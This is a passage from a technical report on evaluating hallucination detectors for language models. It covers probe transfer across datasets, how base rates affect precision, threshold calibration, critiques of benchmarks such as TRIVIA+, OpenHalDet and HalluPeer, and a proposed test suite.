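where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose one activation separates right from wrong answers by two standard deviations on the first dataset and is pure noise on the second, while another activation does the reverse. A probe trained only on the first dataset would score 0.92 there and 0.50 on the second. A probe trained on both could add the two activations together and score 0.84 on each, although the datasets share no signal.

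Poor transfer from a single dataset doesn't rule out a general signal either. Suppose a general signal separates right and wrong answers by one standard deviation on every dataset, and each dataset also has its own clue that separates them by two. A linear probe trained on one dataset gives the clue twice the weight of the general signal. On a new dataset, that clue is only noise, and the AUROC falls from 0.94 to 0.62. With ten training datasets of equal size, each clue gets a fifth of the weight of the general signal, and the AUROC on a new dataset rises to 0.72, compared with a maximum of 0.76 from the general signal alone.

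| Training data | General signal plus a clue in each dataset | Separate signals only |
|---|---|---|
| The test dataset | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| One other dataset | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Ten other datasets | 0.72 | 0.50 |

If there is a general signal, the probe should transfer better to an unseen dataset as researchers add training datasets with different topics, formats and clues, whereas if each skill has its own signal, more datasets should help only when one of them requires the same skill as the test dataset. A probe that only detects uncertainty could also improve with more data, so the likelihood-based detector that Orgad and colleagues used would be a suitable baseline.

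Current evidence suggests that closed-book factual datasets share a signal that detectors can use. The evidence is weaker for a signal that also covers mathematics, common-sense reasoning and questions with supplied passages. Even the factual signal may mostly reflect the model's uncertainty. Researchers could test this by training a probe on one dataset and having it choose among several answers to the same question from another. A probe that only recognised hard questions would choose no better than chance. Orgad and colleagues ran a similar test with probes trained and tested on the same dataset.

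## What a test suite needs to predict reliability in use

An operator who withholds doubtful answers has to choose a detector and a threshold before seeing labels for new questions. The choice depends on how many wrong answers the detector catches, how many right answers it flags, and what it costs to run. The detector with the highest AUROC can therefore be a bad choice for a particular service.

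### Caught errors and false alarms

Suppose that at a fixed threshold a detector catches a share $t$ of the wrong answers and flags a share $f$ of the right ones. If the base rate is $\pi$, its precision, the share of flagged answers that really are wrong, is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}.$$

The table applies this to 1,000 answers and a detector that catches 80% of errors and flags 20% of right answers.

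| Base rate | Errors caught | Errors missed | Right answers flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 | 100 | 100 | 80% |
| 20% | 160 | 40 | 160 | 50% |
| 5% | 40 | 10 | 190 | 17% |
| 1% | 8 | 2 | 198 | 4% |

If 5% of answers are wrong and the detector catches 80% of them, it can flag no more than 4.2% of right answers to reach a precision of 50%.

The base rate, the share of answers that are wrong, can also change which detector is better. Suppose detector A flags 60% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones, while detector B flags 90% and 30%. Flagged answers are withheld, and showing a user a wrong answer does 10 times as much harm as withholding a right one. If withholding a right answer counts as 1 unit of harm, the average harm per answer is $10\pi(1-t) + (1-\pi)f$, where $\pi$ is the base rate, $t$ is the share of wrong answers flagged, and $f$ is the share of right answers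 flagged. Detector A does less harm when the base rate is below about 7.7%, and detector B does less when it is higher.

| Base rate | No detector | Cautious detector | Eager detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.00 | 2.03 | 0.65 |
| 2% | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.31 |

The eager detector is much better when half the answers are wrong. At a base rate of 2%, it's worse than having no detector.

Detectors with similar AUROCs can perform very differently at a single threshold. Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, report both AUROC and the share of errors caught when a detector flags 10% of correct answers. With Llama-2-13B, lexical similarity has an AUROC of 0.86 on TriviaQA, and semantic entropy has 0.85 on CoQA. At the 10% false-alarm rate, lexical similarity catches only 17% of the errors on TriviaQA, while semantic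 entropy catches 57% on CoQA. The 17% figure had a standard deviation of 14 percentage points over ten repetitions. Tied scores could cause this variation, because a small change in the threshold then flags many answers at once.

These percentages refer to questions, not individual answers. Li, Magesh and Veeravalli sampled 20 answers per question and counted the question as correct only if at least 18 had a ROUGE-L score above 0.3. If 15 of the 20 were right, the question counted as a hallucination, even though a user would probably have received a right answer. The labels therefore partly reflect disagreement between samples, which favours the sampling-based detectors in the study. The rule also put more than half of the questions in the hallucination group.

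### Twenty errors in 1,161 peer reviews

*HalluPeer* (Lin, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors at a naturally occurring base rate. It covers false claims that peer reviews make about the paper under review, such as naming the wrong language model. For training, a language model inserted errors into human-written reviews from the machine-learning conference ICLR. For the final test, two experts read 1,161 authentic reviews from another conference, NeurIPS, without seeing any detector's output, and found such errors in 20 of them, a base rate of 1.7%.

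| Detector | Flawed reviews found, of 20 | False alarms, of 1,141 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned | 20 | 252 | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B, prompted | 19 | 337 | 5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, prompted | 20 | 376 | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 16 | 264 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, prompted | 17 | 3 | 85% |

Lin, Yao and colleagues stress that the fine-tuned Qwen3-32B found all 20 flawed reviews, with a false-positive rate of 22.1%. They don't report its precision, but only 20 of the 272 reviews it flagged were flawed, which gives 7.4%. On the artificial errors, where about half of the reviews were flawed, its precision was 87%. Most of the drop comes from the smaller share of flawed reviews, though the false-positive rate also rose from about 13% to 22%.

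In a separate check, the researchers inspected 200 consecutive flagged cases from a larger set of NeurIPS reviews and confirmed 11 errors, a similar precision of 5.5%.

The fine-tuned detector could still be useful for narrowing down what people have to read, as Lin, Yao and colleagues suggest. It finds three more flawed reviews than Claude Opus 4.7 but raises 249 more false alarms, so it is the better choice only if missing a flawed review is more than 83 times as bad as having to check a sound one. Because there are only 20 flawed reviews, the share each detector finds is also uncertain, with a 95% interval of 83% to 100% for the fine-tuned detector and 62% to 97% for Claude Opus 4.7.

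Here each review is scored as a whole, so a detector gets credit for flagging a flawed review even if it flagged the wrong sentence. Longer texts also give it more chances to raise a false alarm. If a review had 30 sentences and the detector had a 0.83% chance of wrongly flagging each sound one, it would flag 22% of sound reviews. A false-alarm rate for sentences therefore can't be used as the rate for whole answers.

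People wrote these errors, so the results don't show how well the detectors would work on a language model's answers. But an accurate question-answering service could have a similar base rate of errors, and the same arithmetic would apply.

### Carrying a threshold to new questions

A threshold can fail on new questions even when AUROC stays the same. Suppose a detector's scores for right answers average 0 on dataset A and 1 on dataset B, and wrong answers average 2 points higher than right ones on both. If the scores for each group of answers are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the AUROC is 0.92 on both datasets.

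| Threshold | A: errors caught | A: right answers flagged | B: errors caught | B: right answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set separately for each dataset | 76% | 10% | 76% | 10% |
| One threshold, 10% false alarms overall | 52% | 3% | 86% | 17% |
| A's threshold used on both | 76% | 10% | 96% | 39% |

The second row applies if the two datasets contribute equal numbers of right answers. The false-alarm rates for the two groups of users are then very different, even though the pooled rate is 10%.

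Li, Magesh and Veeravalli pooled CoQA and TriviaQA in this way. With Llama-2-13B, lexical similarity caught 67% of errors on CoQA, 17% on TriviaQA and 52% on the combined set, each time at a 10% false-alarm rate. The 52% doesn't show how many errors the shared threshold caught in each dataset or how the false alarms divided between them. The researchers also set each threshold using labels from the test set, so they didn't test what happens when an operator applies an existing threshold to new data.

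Their own method offers a more principled way to set thresholds. It compares a new question's score with the scores of $N$ calibration questions that the model answers correctly, and computes

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of calibration scores at least as high}}{1 + N}.$$

If 49 of 999 calibration questions score at least as high as the new one, $p$ is 0.05. Flagging every question with $p$ of 0.10 or less gives at most 10% false alarms on average, as long as the calibration questions and the new ones come from the same distribution. This stops being true when users start asking a different kind of question.

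The full method combines such values from four detectors and has a theoretical limit on false alarms. The experiments didn't test that limit, because the researchers adjusted the cut-off to reach a 10% false-alarm rate. The combination had the highest AUROC on both datasets for three of the four models, so it is a promising way to avoid relying on one detector's rank. But all four detectors compare sampled answers, so combining them can't catch an error that the model repeats every time.

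### Criteria for a benchmark

*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* proposes seven properties for a benchmark:

1. The hallucinations arise naturally, without anyone inserting them or telling a model to make them.
2. People have verified the test labels.
3. The tasks include long passages, in which errors are hard to find.
4. The training labels contain realistic mistakes, because operators rarely have perfect labels.
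5. The errors include both claims that contradict the passage and claims that the passage neither supports nor contradicts.
6. Several language models wrote the answers.
7. The questions come from several subject areas.

None of the 23 benchmarks the paper reviews has all seven properties. HaluEval lacks the first property because ChatGPT wrote its errors on request. FACTS, DelucionQA and HaluEval-Wild don't release the models' answers, so nobody can run new detectors on them. DelucionQA also covers only questions about a car manual. RAGTruth has natural errors and human labels, but the passages in its question-answering part average only about 1,300 characters. The most common gap is the fourth property, which all 23 lack as released.

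The list is a useful minimum, but a benchmark could have every property on it and still mislead an operator. It could have an unrealistic base rate, contain only English, or use the same dataset to train and test probes. The fourth property matters only for detectors that need training.

#### What TRIVIA+ found

The paper's own benchmark, TRIVIA+, has 3,224 answers from three models, with passages averaging 9,300 characters. Annotators labelled each sentence, and a single unsupported sentence made the whole answer count as a hallucination. In the paper's example, an answer about the Battle of Gettysburg counts as one because it mentions "over 50,000 casualties", a figure missing from the passage.

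Individual annotators labelled sentences correctly about 77% of the time after training, and Fleiss' kappa among three annotators was only 0.46. The researchers therefore collected two to six votes per sentence.

TRIVIA+ includes only questions for which the largest model's answer had a ROUGE-L score below 0.1. This raised the share of hallucinations to 35%, which made better use of the annotators' time. Because the selection inflates the frequency of natural errors, a detector's precision on TRIVIA+ doesn't predict its precision in use. Even within this set, the share of hallucinations ranges from 18% for the largest model to 43% for Mixtral-8x7B, and from 14% on questions about COVID to 50% on DROP, a dataset that requires reasoning about paragraphs.

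The next table compares three detectors on RAGTruth and TRIVIA+. This version of SelfCheckGPT compares the answer with three samples from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the judge is the same model prompted to say whether the passage supports the answer.

| Detector | RAGTruth, AUROC | TRIVIA+, AUROC | TRIVIA+, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.586 | 0.795 | 0.675 |
| LLM judge | 0.825 | 0.766 | 0.694 |
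| Fine-tuned Mistral-7B | 0.871 | 0.777 | 0.663 |

Detector rankings can be unstable even across datasets that supply passages, contain natural errors and have human labels. RAGTruth and TRIVIA+ both meet these criteria, but SelfCheckGPT trails by 0.24 or more on RAGTruth and has the highest AUROC on TRIVIA+. The three AUROCs on TRIVIA+ are too close to establish a new order, but SelfCheckGPT's deficit has clearly disappeared.

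The ranking on TRIVIA+ also depends on the metric. The judge outputs only yes or no, so its AUROC is the average of the share of errors it catches (82%) and the share of correct answers it passes (71%). Detectors with continuous scores can gain AUROC from their performance at thresholds an operator would never use.

F1 has the opposite problem because it depends on the threshold and the base rate. The researchers chose the thresholds that gave SelfCheckGPT and the fine-tuned model their best F1 on the test set, which an operator couldn't do. They say they did this because the share of hallucinations differed between the validation and test sets. On RAGTruth, their precision, recall and accuracy figures imply a base rate of about 18% in the test set, compared with 29% in the whole dataset.

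The paper concludes that every detector gets sharply worse on long passages, but part of the drop in F1 occurs because hallucinations are less common there. As passages grow from under 1,000 characters to over 5,000, the judge's F1 falls from 0.71 to 0.62, while the share of answers that are hallucinated falls from 40% to 28%. The F1 of a judge that caught 82% of hallucinations and flagged 29% of correct answers at every length would still fall from 0.73 to 0.64. The F1 of SelfCheckGPT and the fine-tuned model falls by more than 0.2, so long passages probably make hallucinations harder for those two to detect.

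### OpenHalDet against the same criteria

OpenHalDet is strong on natural answers and variety but weak on labels.

| Criterion | OpenHalDet |
|---|---|
| Natural hallucinations | Yes, the tested models write the answers |
| Human-verified test labels | No, GPT-4o-mini labels every answer |
| Long passages | Partly, it supplies passages but excludes very long contexts |
| Realistic mistakes in training labels | Yes, but without clean labels for comparison |
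| Contradictions and unsupported claims | Both may occur, under one label |
| Several language models | Yes, five from two families |
| Several subject areas | Yes, 17 datasets |

Test labels from a language model are risky because detectors that resemble the labelling model gain the most from them. On TRIVIA+, when a language model supplied the labels, the F1 of a judge with three solved examples in its prompt rose from 0.69 to 0.93, while the fine-tuned model's F1 rose only from 0.66 to 0.71.

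In OpenHalDet, the self-assessment detectors use the Llama or Qwen model being tested, so they don't share a model with the labeller, GPT-4o-mini. But the probes train on GPT-4o-mini's labels, so they can score higher by reproducing its labelling mistakes. Perplexity doesn't have this advantage because it isn't trained on the labels.

OpenHalDet also limits what an operator can conclude by dropping refusals, training and testing on parts of the same dataset, and ranking detectors by AUROC. But it does measure the resources needed to run detectors, which most comparisons don't.

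### Specifying a better suite

A suite for choosing a detector would need the following features.

| Requirement | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|
| The model in use writes the answers | Detectors score well or badly because of another writer's wording |
| Error type, passage, language and length vary separately | Nobody can tell which difference changed the ranking |
| People check labels from every dataset | A labelling rule's mistakes favour some detectors |
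| Length-only and text-only baselines | A detector gets credit for recognising long answers or stock phrases |
| Whole datasets held out from training | Probes get credit for clues that exist in one dataset |
| Thresholds fixed before the final test | The false-alarm rate holds only on the test set |
| Intervals on ranks | Readers mistake near-ties for an order |
| Results at several realistic base rates | Precision collapses when errors are rare |
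| Refusals counted separately | A change in refusals looks like a change in detection |
| Full running costs | The winner is too slow or fails on some inputs |

A detector's score can depend on which model wrote the answers. ReDeEP detects hallucinations using a model's attention and internal predictions. In RAGTruth tests reported in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, its AUROC was 0.798 when Llama-2-13B processed its own answers and 0.727 when it processed answers from all six models. With Llama-2-7B, the drop was only 0.01. The answers themselves also differed between the two tests, so authorship may not explain the whole drop.

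To separate the factors that affect the ranking, researchers could ask each question with and without a passage, in two languages, and with a request for either a name or a full sentence. This gives eight versions of each question. Comparing rankings between versions that differ in only one factor shows that factor's effect. All eight versions of a question have to stay together, either in the training data or in the test data.

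Researchers can't assign an error type to each question in advance, because the type depends on the model. They can instead sample 20 answers to each closed-book question, record how often the model repeats its wrong answer, and report results separately for repeated and varying errors. The suite should include questions about misconceptions so that both groups of errors are large enough.

If a detector catches about 80% of errors, measuring that share to within 5 percentage points takes roughly 250 labelled wrong answers. If 5% of answers are wrong, a random sample would need 5,000 answers to contain that many, and three annotators labelling every answer would make 15,000 judgements.

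Researchers can save work by labelling a larger share of the answers that at least one detector flags and a smaller share of the rest. They then weight each labelled answer by the inverse of its chance of selection. The sample must include some answers that no detector flags, because otherwise the results would leave out errors that every detector misses.

The length-only and text-only baselines should use the same training datasets and labels as the probes. If a probe beats a baseline only on datasets it trained on, that lead doesn't justify using the probe on other datasets. Researchers should hold out one dataset at a time, but when two share a source, as HaluEval and HaluBench do, they should hold out both together.

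Researchers should set each detector's threshold on the training datasets, for example so that it flags 5% of correct answers, and then report the false-alarm rate at that same threshold on each held-out dataset. If that rate varies from 1% to 20% across datasets, the detector is hard to use even if its AUROC is high.

The formula above gives precision at other base rates, so services with different error rates can use the same test. This works only if the mix of errors stays similar. A better model may make fewer errors because it no longer makes the ones that are easy to detect, and the detector would then catch a smaller share of those that remain.

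To show how uncertain each detector's rank is, researchers can resample the test questions 1,000 times, rank all the detectors each time, and report the range that contains 95% of each detector's ranks. When several questions share a passage, they should resample whole passages instead of individual questions. If a detector's range runs from second to ninth, the results don't show that it's better than the detectors ranked near it.

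A test suite should report how many right answers, wrong answers and non-answers users would get, which avoids having to decide whether a refusal is a hallucination. For example, if a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly, gets 200 wrong and refuses 100, a detector that catches 80% of errors and flags 20% of right answers would withhold 160 wrong answers and 140 right ones. Users would see 560 right answers and 40 wrong ones, and get no answer to the other 400 questions. In TRIVIA+, annotators separately marked questions that can't be answered from the passage and responses that declined to answer, which gives researchers the information they need to report these totals.

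**Running time.** OpenHalDet measured the time to process up to 100 examples with Llama-3.2-3B. Perplexity took 4.5 seconds, while the inference version of SelfCheckGPT took 441 seconds, mostly spent generating five extra answers per question. Their average AUROCs in this small test were almost the same, at 0.773 and 0.770.

However, a single total time can mislead. The semantic entropy probe took 453 seconds, but almost all of that was preparation, and scoring an answer then took less than a millisecond. A busy service prepares the probe once but scores many answers, so a suite should report the two times separately. OpenHalDet's timing table also lists only 5.1 seconds for SAR, which uses the same five extra answers as SelfCheckGPT, so that figure probably leaves out the time to generate them.

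Some detectors also fail to produce a score for some answers. ReDeEP ran out of memory on 14% to 22% of the TRIVIA+ test answers, depending on the model, even on a 95 GB GPU. These were the answers with the longest passages. The researchers gave them a neutral score of 0.5, but an operator would need another rule for them.

### Testing whether the suite's ranking holds

A test suite is useful for choosing a detector if its ranking predicts the ranking in settings outside the suite. OpenHalDet's results allow a rough test of this. The next table treats its eight question-answering datasets as the suite and its other tasks as new settings. Each figure is a rank correlation, calculated for this report across 17 rows of results, between average AUROC on question answering and average AUROC on the new task.

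| New setting | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Use of software tools | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Summaries | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Answers from retrieved text | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Mathematics | 0.85 | 0.32 |
| Science problems | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Multilingual reading (Belebele) | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Code | 0.20 | −0.10 |

The detectors' ranking on question answering predicts their ranking on tool use well for both models, but barely predicts their ranking on code. How well it predicts their ranking on mathematics depends on the model. Using more datasets doesn't necessarily improve the prediction. The ranking on TriviaQA alone correlates with the ranking on Belebele at 0.23 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.49 for Qwen3-8B. Averaging eight datasets improves the prediction for one model and slightly worsens it for the other.

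Li and colleagues retrained the probes on each new task, which favors the suite in this test. An operator without labels would have to use a probe trained on the old datasets. Li and colleagues also appear to have reversed the scores of detectors that did worse than chance, which hides some failures on new tasks.

A rank correlation gives equal weight to the top and bottom of the list, whereas an operator uses only one detector. A more direct measure is how much the operator loses by following the suite:

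$$\text{loss} = \text{best result in the new setting} - \text{result of the suite's first choice}.$$

With Llama-3.1-8B, PRISM ranks first on question answering. On tool use it ranks fourth, with an AUROC of 0.87, a loss of 0.06 compared with the best detector's 0.93. On Belebele it ranks twelfth, with a loss of 0.12. The operator of a real service should calculate the loss from the harm caused by missed errors and false alarms instead of from AUROC.

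#### From artificial errors to authentic ones

*HalluPeer* allows a smaller test that is closer to real use, because it reports results for four detectors on both artificial and authentic errors in NeurIPS reviews. About half of the reviews in the artificial test set were flawed, so to make the comparison fair, the second column gives the average of two rates: the share of flawed reviews found and the share of sound reviews passed.

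| Detector | Accuracy, artificial errors | Balanced accuracy, authentic errors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Qwen3-32B, prompted | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, prompted | 0.56 | 0.84 |

The detector that did best on artificial errors did worst on authentic ones. Fine-tuning raised Qwen3-32B's score by 0.23 on artificial errors but by only 0.06 on authentic ones, so the artificial test greatly overstated how much fine-tuning would help an operator.

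With 20 flawed reviews, finding or missing one changes a detector's score in the second column by 0.025, so the order of the four detectors is uncertain. The two tests may also have used different prompts. GPT-OSS-120B flagged about 80% of the sound reviews in the artificial test and 33% in the authentic one, although people wrote both groups of reviews for the same conference.

#### A proper validation

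Researchers should publish the suite's ranking, thresholds and predicted false-alarm rates before collecting data from new settings. Otherwise, they could adjust the suite until it matched the results. They should then measure how well the ranking holds in those settings and how much an operator would lose by following it. If the full suite predicts no better than the ranking from one easy-to-run dataset, such as TriviaQA, the extra work isn't justified.

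The number of settings matters more than the number of answers when testing whether a suite's ranking of detectors holds in use. Ten thousand answers from one customer-service system can establish the ranking for that system precisely, but they still cover only one setting. Researchers would need perhaps ten or more settings that differ in subject, language and tested model to see where and how often the suite's predictions fail.

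For a live service, the operator could draw a random sample of all answers each month and have people check them. The sample has to include answers the detector withheld. User complaints can't replace this check, because users never see the withheld answers and may not notice plausible errors in the rest. If the service changes its model, the validation has to start again, since a new model can change the base rate and the ranking of the detectors.
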